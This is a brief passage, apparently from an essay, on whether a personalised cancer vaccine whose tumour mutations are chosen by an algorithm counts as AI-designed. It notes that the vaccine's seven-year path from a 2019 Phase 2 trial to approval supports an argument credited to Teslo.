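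Whether the vaccine counts depends on the definition, since people designed its general form and the algorithm selects which of the tumour's mutations to include. Either way, its history fits Teslo's argument quite well. The algorithm can select mutations quickly for each new patient, but the Phase 2 trial began in 2019, about seven years before the approval.
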